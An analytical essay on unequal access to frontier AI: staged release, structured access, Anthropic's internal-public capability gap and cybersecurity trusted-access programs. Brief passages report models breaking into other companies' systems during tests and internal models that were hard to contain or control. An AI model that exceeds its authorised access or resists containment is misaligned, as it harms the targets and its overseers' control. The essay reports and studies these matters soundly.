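# Privileged access to frontier AI and the concentration of its advantages

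## What is privileged access to AI, and why might it undermine the case for augmenting people?

Privileged access to AI is the ability of some people or organisations to use AI models that others cannot, or to use the same models sooner, more heavily or with fewer limits. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Staff of the companies that build these models usually have the best access, along with government agencies and customers whom the companies select. Everyone else waits for public release, when a company makes a model available to anyone who signs up or pays. Publicly released models usually have safeguards, which are training and filters that refuse or block certain requests.

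Unequal access to AI bears on the old hope that computers would augment people. Augmentation means using AI to increase what a person or organisation can do, while people still choose the goals. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) defined it as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Engelbart had in mind diplomats, scientists and attorneys working with computers whose operation stayed subject to "human motivation, purpose, and will".

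In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) turns this hope into an argument about power by contrasting augmentation with automation. A machine that copies what workers already do is a substitute for them, so they lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machine. If a machine instead complements workers by letting them do new things, they remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the value and a voice in decisions. In his reading, augmentation has been more important than automation for most of the past two centuries, and median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820 because an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. He adds that economic power has stayed dispersed because nobody can buy the knowledge in another person's head, but once knowledge is digitized, a company can own it, transfer it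 and concentrate it.

Others favour augmentation for different reasons. *How AI Fails Us* (2024), a paper from Harvard University, argues that building autonomous systems to outperform humans tends to concentrate power in an "engineering elite". *Engineering the future*, a chapter by the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Keep The Future Human*, makes a safety case for AI as a controllable tool, which would give biologists and chemists powerful instruments rather than replace them with a machine. The most expansive version comes from Meta, which has a commercial interest in AI. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promises AI beyond human capacity to billions of people, and predicts that each of them "will become more capable of shaping the future, not less".

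Augmentation is harder to separate from automation than these arguments assume. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the distinction conceptually vague and says it has had too little empirical testing. For example, a tool that lets one lawyer do the work of ten augments that lawyer but may replace the other nine.

That example already contains the objection that the following sections address, which is that "people stay in charge" can be true when very few people are in charge. Workers are safe under Brynjolfsson's reasoning only as long as others cannot do without them, and he acknowledges that no economic law ensures that everyone will share the gains. If a small group has much better tools than everyone else, its members become harder to do without and the rest become easier to ignore, even though no machine has taken charge. Two advocates of augmentation see this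 danger. Aguirre calls the concentration of power a real concern even in a world of AI tools. Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous course for the balance of power would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

### From staged release to structured access

The practice of letting some people use a language model before others can be dated fairly precisely to February 14, 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold this version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. MIT Technology Review noted that the company instead published a version with 117 million parameters, 8%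 of the full size.

In May OpenAI named the policy "staged release", which meant releasing a family of models gradually so that people had time to assess each one. It released a version with 345 million parameters to the public and gave the two larger versions, including the full model, to selected partners in AI and security research. The public got the smaller of these two in August and the full model in November, about six months after the partners.

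Little seems to have been at stake in the delayed release of the full GPT-2 model. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. Other partners showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI reported no strong evidence of actual misuse, and by November other developers had released larger models. This evidence doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or was unnecessary, since either could explain nine months without clear misuse.

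GPT-2 also exposed a limit of the method, because once OpenAI had published a version, it could not take it back or control what people did with it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, therefore classes GPT-2 as "selective disclosure" and proposes structured access instead. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model file on its own servers, where people can't copy it, and lets them use the model through an interface. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what, and how much. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to escape those limits. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered to approved users in 2020. OpenAI forbade some uses and reviewed others case by case.

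The arrangement works only while the file stays secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, first offered access to a hosted version.

Structured access makes finely graded privilege possible. Everyone who downloads a model gets the same file, but a developer who provides access through an interface can give each user a different model, quota or set of refusals, and can change the terms at any time. Shevlane expected critics to say that this centralises power in developers' hands, and he offered two answers. First, governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. Second, publishing a model for all to download spreads less power than it appears to, because each user gains the freedom to use it but no say over how others do. The weak do not necessarily gain the most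 either. Making handcuffs widely available does not equalise the power to arrest, and an employee cannot simply start using a worker-surveillance system on the boss.

The second answer gives good reason to doubt that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, would solve the problem by themselves. The first concedes the critics' point for as long as the outside rules are missing. Stanford University's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Five years later, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, found that AI companies were still setting the terms ad hoc, and asked what published criteria they used and what recourse excluded users had. The stakes had also risen by then. *Why Is Cutting-Edge AI Not Made Available to the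 General Public?* (Tanabe, 2026) sees a possible two-tier system in Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected institutions and companies.

### Five kinds of privilege

Access can be better in five respects. The examples are invented.

- It can come earlier. A game studio receives a new model in March. Its competitors receive the same model in June, when the studio's game is already on sale.
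- It can be to a stronger model. A chemist at an AI company designs a battery material with a model that the company does not sell. A university chemist tries the same with the company's best public model and fails.
- It can be less restricted by safeguards. Two consultants ask the same model to prove that attackers could exploit a flaw in a hospital's software. The one whom the developer has vetted gets working code, and the other gets a refusal.
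- It can be larger in quantity, with more computing per user. Two law firms use one model on the same lawsuit. One runs a thousand copies overnight through every document, while the other reaches its daily limit before lunch.
- It can be better informed about what is coming. An investor who has watched a demonstration of an unreleased model sells her shares in a translation agency. A week later a publisher, knowing nothing of the model, signs a ten-year contract with the agency.

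In practice these overlap. In May 2019, GPT-2's partners had a stronger model than the public. The public had the same model by November, so the partners' access turned out to be earlier as well. A trusted-access program gives vetted users a stronger, earlier or less restricted model than the public gets, so it can combine three of the five.

Differences in how much AI people can use are easy to overlook because everyone appears to have the same product. Asia Times (2026) calls this disparity "token inequality", after the word fragments developers use to measure usage, and compares it to giving one engineer an automated factory and another a calculator with a daily cap. The comparison comes from an opinion piece and is probably exaggerated for most work, where people are also limited by their own time to read and decide. It fits better where software can run for days without supervision.

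Knowing what an AI model can do is a privilege even for people who never use it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, gives the example of image generators without safeguards. People who don't know that such a system can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene may be fooled by pictures that informed people can distrust. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) adds "know-nots" to the haves and have-nots of the digital divide.

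### Access, skill, wealth and chips

Several other inequalities produce similar results, and it is easy to mistake them for privileged access. They call for different remedies.

Skill is the clearest example of an advantage that does not come from privileged access. Engelbart's system consisted of a person together with artifacts, language, methods and training, and he expected a new machine to achieve little in untrained hands. RUSI also stresses that the operator's skill and the surrounding software are crucial to what a model achieves. If two accountants have identical subscriptions and one gets far more from hers, the other needs training rather than more access.

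Access and wealth overlap, but they are different. A useful test is whether a person could get the same thing by paying the listed price. Someone who cannot afford a costly subscription is limited by wealth, whereas even a billionaire lacks access if the developer would turn them away at any price. Either can limit how much someone uses. A small firm's budget may cap its use, or a developer short of computing power may ration it and serve favoured customers first.

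Having access to powerful AI is quite different from owning it or the chips it runs on. An expert survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), groups the two together when it describes the risk of power centralising among those with "access to or ownership of" powerful AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI* (2025) uses "compute divide" for the gap between those who can afford to develop frontier models and those who cannot, including whole regions. A country without data centres may still have excellent access to models that run elsewhere, but the owner can withdraw the service. Brynjolfsson draws on the economics of contracts to argue that whoever owns an indispensable asset has bargaining power over those who need it. The advantage that customers get from privileged access therefore depends on terms set by the developer, especially one with its own chips.

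### The objection in five premises

The claim that augmentation will empower a narrow elite rests on five premises, and different evidence would refute each.

1. Some groups have markedly better access than the public. For developers, the thing to measure is the internal-public gap: the difference, in months or in capability, between the best model a company uses itself and the best it offers the public. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, can begin well before release or without any release at all. The premise fails if companies release their best models within weeks and at full strength, or if open-weight models keep level with them.

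2. Better access gives a real advantage. Researchers speak of uplift, the measured improvement in someone's results from using an AI model, compared with a stated alternative. The alternative that matters here is the best public model, because nearly everyone can use that. If equally skilled people did just as well with the public model as with the restricted one, the privilege would be a matter of prestige. RUSI warns that companies' pre-release tests say little about a model's value in a particular operation.

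3. The advantage grows. A compounding advantage is a lead that helps to produce a larger lead, as opposed to one that its holder merely keeps. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes one such loop, in which computing power yields better models, better models attract customers, and revenue pays for more computing power. A faster loop would be recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. Leads that shrink as rivals catch up would count against the premise. Meta provides material for both sides: Zuckerberg writes that competitors copy innovations within months, and also that a self-improving system might come to outweigh everyone else's combined.

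4. It is an advantage over others, which general gains do not cancel. Zuckerberg's own thought experiment shows why. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. This is exclusive access, where one small group can use a capability that nobody else has, and the opponent is no better off for having a lawyer who has also improved a little. Medicine is different, because a patient whom a new drug cures loses nothing if someone else had it first. To refute the premise, one would have to show that most of what AI gives people resembles the drug, or that in contests a good public model is enough to hold off a better private one.

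5. The advantage can become control that others cannot check. Concentration of power means growth in a small group's ability to decide matters for others without their consent or check. METR fears that a few employees could decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. But unequal power is common, and societies often correct it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) insists that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment: one must also explain why the available means of correction fail. Courts, elections, regulators or rival companies that could still see what the favoured group was doing, and stop it, would defeat the premise.

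The premises can fail separately, with different results. If only the premise about growth fails, the same few groups keep getting head starts, which is unfair and perhaps lucrative, but others can still catch up unless one head start lasts long enough for a step that nobody can reverse. If only the last premise fails, an elite pulls ahead in wealth and influence but remains answerable to everyone else. Privileged groups must also be able to escape correction before augmentation leads to the outcome that its advocates hoped to avoid by keeping people in charge.

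## How far ahead are the models that AI companies keep for their own staff?

Most of the evidence on the gap between internal and public models concerns Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2026 its staff had access to new models between a few weeks and about three and a half months before the public did. That lead is modest, but it represents more capability than a lead of the same length did two years earlier, because models now improve faster. It could also become permanent for some models if companies decide never to release them.

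### Why release comes after staff use

While training a model, developers save checkpoints, which are working copies of the model as it exists at that point. A company's staff can use a promising checkpoint while training continues, and the public gets a later version.

Testing accounts for part of the wait before release. Anthropic gave outside testers at METR 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff (METR, 2026). Ten business days is short compared with a gap of months, but the wait grows if testers find a serious problem, because the developers then have to fix the model and test it again.

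Safeguards take time too, because they must stop dangerous requests without blocking too many legitimate ones. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Axios reported that the company would first refine new safeguards on Opus, its less powerful line of models, where mistakes would matter less.

Staff don't have to wait for this work. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, as saying that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged switching off safeguards or monitoring in tests during which their models broke into other companies' systems. These tests show that an internal model can be less restricted than the public version, as well as available earlier, but they don't establish that employees use unrestricted models for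 everyday work.

Releasing a model also requires chips, because a public model may have to serve millions of people and strong models use a great deal of computing. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news account of research by METR, gives figures for an unreleased Anthropic model called Model 4. In the company's tests, the model read about 10 million tokens and wrote 94,000 in an average agentic coding task. A developer short of chips may prefer to keep such a model for its own researchers until it can run the model with less computing.

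Commercial incentives can shorten or lengthen the delay before a model's release. A company that holds back a good model risks losing customers, and competition is intense. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released more than a dozen models in about a month in the autumn of 2026, according to Palazzolo in *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*. But *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose model speeds up research has a strong incentive to keep that model to itself. Once a model is public, other developers can use it for their own research or train their models on its answers.

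Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is delaying a model's release to protect the public or to protect its lead, and a single delay can do both.

### Claude Mythos, from staff to the public

The case with the clearest dates is Claude Mythos.

- **February 24, 2026:** Anthropic began using a first version internally, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that criticises the delay. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also marks internal access to Mythos Preview and its release as two separate events.
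- **April 7:** Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model and its tests, called it the company's most capable to date.
- **June 9:** Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

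The selected organisations therefore got access six weeks after staff, and the public got it fifteen weeks after staff. The public's wait was shorter in calendar time than its nine-month wait for the full GPT-2.

However, the model changed during these intervals. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* scored an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview and a "much stronger" version from April on hacking ability. The selected organisations got the stronger version. Staff did not have that version in February, so the organisations waited less than six weeks for it.

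For some kinds of work, however, the public's wait was longer than fifteen weeks. The safeguards diverted some requests to a weaker model, so the people making them still had no access to Mythos-level ability for those tasks after June. Access to Fable was also interrupted when the US government placed export controls on the model, and later calculations of the gap have to allow for a period when it was rolled back.

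### Access inside the company

Access varies widely among a company's staff. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that a company may limit a new model to one closed-off group of employees. Companies restrict information in a similar way. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay on what people learn by working at an AI company, estimates that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher and the chief executive, which would still leave the employee knowing much less than the chief executive.

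A new model can therefore reach a small team first, then most of the company, then selected customers and finally the public. For concentration of power, the delay between the small team and the rest of the company matters as much as the delay between selected customers and the public, because an engineer in another department may know only slightly more than a customer about what the company's strongest model can do.

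Employees may also have more computing power than customers. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR they now give the company's internal agents ten research ideas at once to see which work. One said that they were limited only by ideas and computing power, and no longer by writing code. Staff evidently have enough computing power to run many agents in parallel, but less than they would like. A wealthy customer can also pay to run ten agents, so the staff's advantage in computing power may be smaller than it seems to someone with an ordinary subscription.

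### The gap in capability

Dates show only how long people wait for a model. The fullest evidence of how much better it is than the one they already have is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One of METR's charts puts Anthropic's public and internal models on a common scale called AECI.

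AECI is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Both rest on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare people who took different tests. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If a is 0.2, to take an invented value, a model five points stronger should score 73%. The calculation finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together. Only differences in C affect the expected scores, so a model at 180 is not "twice as capable" as one at 90.

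新智元 reports that Model 4, the best internal model in this comparison, scored 178.6 on AECI. Two released models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, scored 174.5 and 172.5, so Model 4 was about 4 points ahead of the better one.

That lead is imprecise. Model 4 scored above 50% on all fifteen benchmarks that Anthropic used to test it, so none was hard enough to show clearly where its ability ends. METR also found that three of the fifteen had faulty or excessively hard questions. Without those three, Model 4's score rose by 1.1 points, about a quarter of its lead over Opus 5.5.

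METR also depended heavily on Anthropic, the company it was assessing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's researchers did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and that much of their evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to 新智元, the redacted material included a table of expected scores for models due in the following months, so outsiders can see how large the gap was in early autumn but not how large Anthropic expected it to become.

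### An average gap of five points

*If it's not safe for the public*, a LessWrong post by Brinton, uses METR's chart to compare internal and public capabilities day by day. The comparison runs from late February 2026, when the early version of Mythos Preview appears on the chart, to late September, when Model 4 appears. The average gap over that period was about 5 points, or 5.4 points after accounting for the time when Fable was rolled back.

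The gap grows when staff receive a new model and shrinks when the public gets one close to it. An average lead of 5 points could therefore mean a lead of 10 points for half the period and none for the other half.

The individual gaps varied a good deal. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's figures, estimates from a graph that Opus 4.6, released in February, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview, in April, about 161, so people without access to Mythos Preview were about 8 points behind. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found much smaller gaps, of 1.6 to 1.7 points, between two internal models and public models with the same dates on METR's chart. In dprkay's view, each pair probably consists of different checkpoints of one underlying model.

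Brinton's average may be too low for the best-placed insiders. METR dated each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so the calculation leaves out any earlier use by a small team. The average may be too high for a typical month, because the period it covers begins just as a large gap opened. It also covers only seven months at one company, and other developers may release their models faster or slower.

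### Converting points into months

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its public index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 5-point gap represents about 4.3 months of progress (5 ÷ 14 × 12). This estimate holds only if a point on AECI is worth the same as a point on Epoch's index, which is not a safe assumption. AECI uses results for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. The reference page *Epoch AI* says the scores are not directly comparable because so little links the two sets of data.

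Using AECI's own rate of growth is safer. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. The table converts the gaps into time at both rates.

| Comparison | Gap in AECI points | Months at 15 points a year | Months at 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal and public models with the same date | 1.6–1.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
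| Model 4 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Brinton's average | 5 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 | 8 | 6.4 | 3.3 |

The last column is the better guide to how long the public will take to catch up, because it uses the recent pace. At that pace, Brinton's average gap is about two months, half as long as at the 14-point rate. The column for 15 points a year shows how long Anthropic would once have needed to make the same progress.

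The recent pace is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, and Bot Mutiny reports that the central estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. At 1.4 times Anthropic's earlier rate of 15 points a year, Brinton's 5 points would equal just under three months of progress. METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

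The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting point. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a rate of 28.8 points a year for growth since Opus 4.5, but 67.4 for growth since Opus 4.6, because the second period is shorter and dominated by the large jump to Mythos Preview. A single jump would not justify using a faster rate for later months, so METR tested whether the faster growth had lasted. Using only models up to Mythos 5, it predicted the scores of four later models. Predictions that assumed lasting faster growth missed by 1.9 points, compared with 3.9 for those that assumed a one-time jump.

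A separate estimate puts the usual lag at 2 to 6 weeks for updates to existing models and 1 to 3 months for newly trained ones. This fits most of the figures at the recent AECI rate, despite seeming to conflict with a gap of 4.3 months. At that rate, the small gaps dprkay found come to about three weeks, and Brinton's average to about two months. The fifteen weeks between staff use of Mythos and the launch of Fable 5 are somewhat above the range, as one might expect for a model its developer considered unusually dangerous.

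### When the delay stays the same but the gap grows

The capability gap depends on how long the public waits and how fast models improve in the meantime. A three-month delay leaves the public 3.5 points behind if models improve by 14 points a year, and 7 points behind if they improve by 28. A company could therefore double its lead without changing its release schedule. To keep the gap at 3.5 points at the faster rate, it would have to cut the delay to six weeks.

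Promises about release times are a weak protection for the public, because as progress speeds up, a three-month delay means a larger gap in capability between public and internal models. Safety testing also makes the delay harder to shorten, because stronger models may need more of it.

It is less clear whether a 7-point lead gives someone twice the practical advantage of a 3.5-point lead. Both models may be good enough for many everyday tasks, but even a small difference in score could be decisive for a task that the public model always fails and the internal one sometimes completes.

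### Models that staff consider too powerful to release

All these calculations assume that a model, or one as good, eventually reaches the public. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on November 24, reports that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates say that the unreleased models are "far more powerful" than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also say that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or to stop training new ones.

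OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It also said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow for more security work. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that it has much stronger models than it sells.

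The report has enough sources that it is unlikely to reflect the views of one disgruntled employee, but readers cannot tell how many of them had used the models or how many work at each company. Some sources want the companies to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Executives may be content for investors to believe that their company has an extraordinary model it has not released.

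METR's chart is also hard to reconcile with "far more powerful". It puts Model 4 only about 4 points ahead of Opus 5.5, half the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The companies may have trained stronger models by late November, or the sources may have meant abilities that benchmarks measure poorly. Mills gives the example of mathematical research, where an unreleased version of Claude had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

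Some of the people Mills describes would keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. The public could then gain from a model without being able to direct it. The public's wait for access would have no end date, and outsiders could learn how far behind they were only if the companies published test scores for models that nobody else could use.

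## How do selected customers get stronger or earlier models?

Selected customers get most of their advantage through trusted-access programs, in which the developer checks who they are and what they want to do. The best-documented programs are for cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may ask a model for the same thing. Customers who pay more or have a close relationship with the developer also get other advantages, such as higher usage limits and the chance to test models before launch.

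### How a trusted-access program works

A user may first learn that a program exists when a model refuses a request. In an example from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber*, someone asks for code that exploits a published flaw in the web software React, to check that a fix works. The default model declines, or a filter flags the chat as a possible security risk and gives the program's address.

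The customer then applies. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual shows government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and how they will use the model.

By default, approval covers only work on a customer's own systems and independent bug hunting. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a second approval for each service. Its staff must review the results before the client sees them, and the client can't prompt the model. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves, so an approved firm can't simply resell its access.

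Next the developer relaxes the safeguards: the filters, the model's trained refusals or both. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. Daybreak is OpenAI's cyber defence program. Its Blue tier removes the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, while its Red tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with extra training in security work. OpenAI tested them on advanced requests, such as getting around a login:

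- Sol with its filters completed 1.5% of the requests.
- Sol without them, in the Blue tier, completed 2.0%.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber, in the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

For these requests, nearly all the resistance came from the model's training, so removing the filters made little difference. Removing them probably matters more for everyday defensive work, which OpenAI did not design its test to measure.

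The Red tier's model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, refuses fewer requests than Sol, but it isn't always more capable. It beat Sol in one test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Sol did better in a harder test of the same skill under the standard limit of 300 turns, and in a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks the cyber model's reports in that last test were sometimes too short.

Customers give up some privacy in return for looser safeguards. Anthropic requires approved customers to let it retain their data to watch for misuse, and by default its program requires human review of requests that automated systems flag. A company that tests its own software may therefore leave Anthropic with a record of the software's weaknesses. But organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. OpenAI warns that its more permissive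 models may not be available to customers who want no data stored, especially those who come through another company's platform, where OpenAI sees less of what they do.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a customer's special access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. If a company adds more people than its tier allows, all of its workspaces automatically lose the access until it is back under the limit.

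### Project Glasswing, from about 50 members to open applications

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. Nine of the eleven outside partners were technology companies (NVIDIA, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services). The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

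Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so their head start over the public was longer than the nine weeks between the announcement and the launch of Fable 5.

On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). The same article cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access. Members had to meet security requirements first. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reports that Anthropic worked on the rollout with the US government, existing members and others in the security industry.

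At that point a public release still looked distant. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities. It wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. Yet it launched Fable 5 to the public only a week later. It probably settled for safeguards that were strong but imprecise, since Fable's also block a great deal of harmless security work.

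From August 21, customers could also use Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in the product Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The company planned to add the model to its partners' security tools as well.

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a less exclusive program, the original Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as free and says it let professionals do legitimate security work with fewer interruptions, but only on the Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 Anthropic merged the two programs and opened Mythos to applications. By then Glasswing's partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

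Firms that Glasswing had left out could apply for Mythos directly six months after the founders got access. Approved firms got the current version, Mythos 5.1, which was the same model the founders had. But the founders had already used earlier versions for six months to repair their software and learn how to work with the model.

### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers. All three include Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later releases, but they differ in how far Anthropic loosens the cyber safeguards. In the table, API means the interface through which a customer's own software uses a model.

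| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks to test systems, including writing exploits | Authorised attacks to test critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
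| Plans | All paid plans and the API | Enterprise and the API | Enterprise and the API |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The security requirements get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor authentication and replace its API keys, the passwords its software uses, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it must also stop using long-lived keys and adopt phishing-resistant logins. Red Team Access also requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and restrictions on outgoing network traffic.

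Red Team applicants must also prove their experience. An established testing firm can cite an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a report, contract or client reference from the past twelve months. This route excludes new firms, even those with highly skilled staff.

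Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks, and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into this tier.

Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, physical damage, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier, and warns that the models may still refuse some permitted work.

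### One model in two forms

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable is for the public and, like Anthropic's other generally available models, has what Anthropic calls conservative safeguards, which "block most cyber work". Mythos is for customers in the Cyber Verification Program, with the cyber safeguards loosened according to their tier.

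The developer can change a customer's access by changing a setting, without training a second model. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a customer of the earlier program, says the company has "adjusted the safeguards" on the recipient's account for the uses described in the application.

How much the split matters depends on the customer's work. A novelist gains nothing from Mythos that Fable doesn't offer, but a penetration tester, who attacks systems with their owners' permission, may find Fable almost useless for the central part of the job. Overall capability scores such as AECI can therefore understate the gap, because two customers may be using equally capable models even though one of them cannot use the capability they need.

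Approval for cyber work does not loosen safeguards in other fields. Anthropic keeps its safeguards for research biology in every tier, so a virologist whose requests the model blocks has to use a separate Life Sciences Verification Program.

The cyber program, which offers looser safeguards, excludes users of Claude's free plan. Independent researchers can get Defense Access but can't apply for the higher tiers, however skilled they are. Companies on a Team plan can't apply for the higher tiers either. Customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, currently need an exemption from data retention because Bedrock doesn't support the human review that the program normally requires.

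### OpenAI's larger first group

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. On April 14, a week after Glasswing began, it announced a much larger expansion that would extend the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

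OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reads partly as a criticism of closed groups like Anthropic's Glasswing, although it doesn't name the company. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria for access and wanted to automate the checks on applicants over time. Automation would especially help small applicants, because checking a freelancer's passport with software costs no more than checking an executive's.

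The figures of thousands and about 50 describe different kinds of access, so the contrast is smaller than they suggest. Most people in OpenAI's program got existing models that refused less often, much as customers of Anthropic's original Cyber Verification Program did. They still had to obey OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists data theft, making malware and unauthorised testing among the activities the program was meant to prevent. The closer equivalent to Glasswing was GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI reserved for the highest tiers and gave first to a limited number of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

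By August, OpenAI had reorganised this access into Daybreak's Blue and Red tiers. Both are open to approved individuals as well as organisations, so a freelancer can reach a higher tier at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

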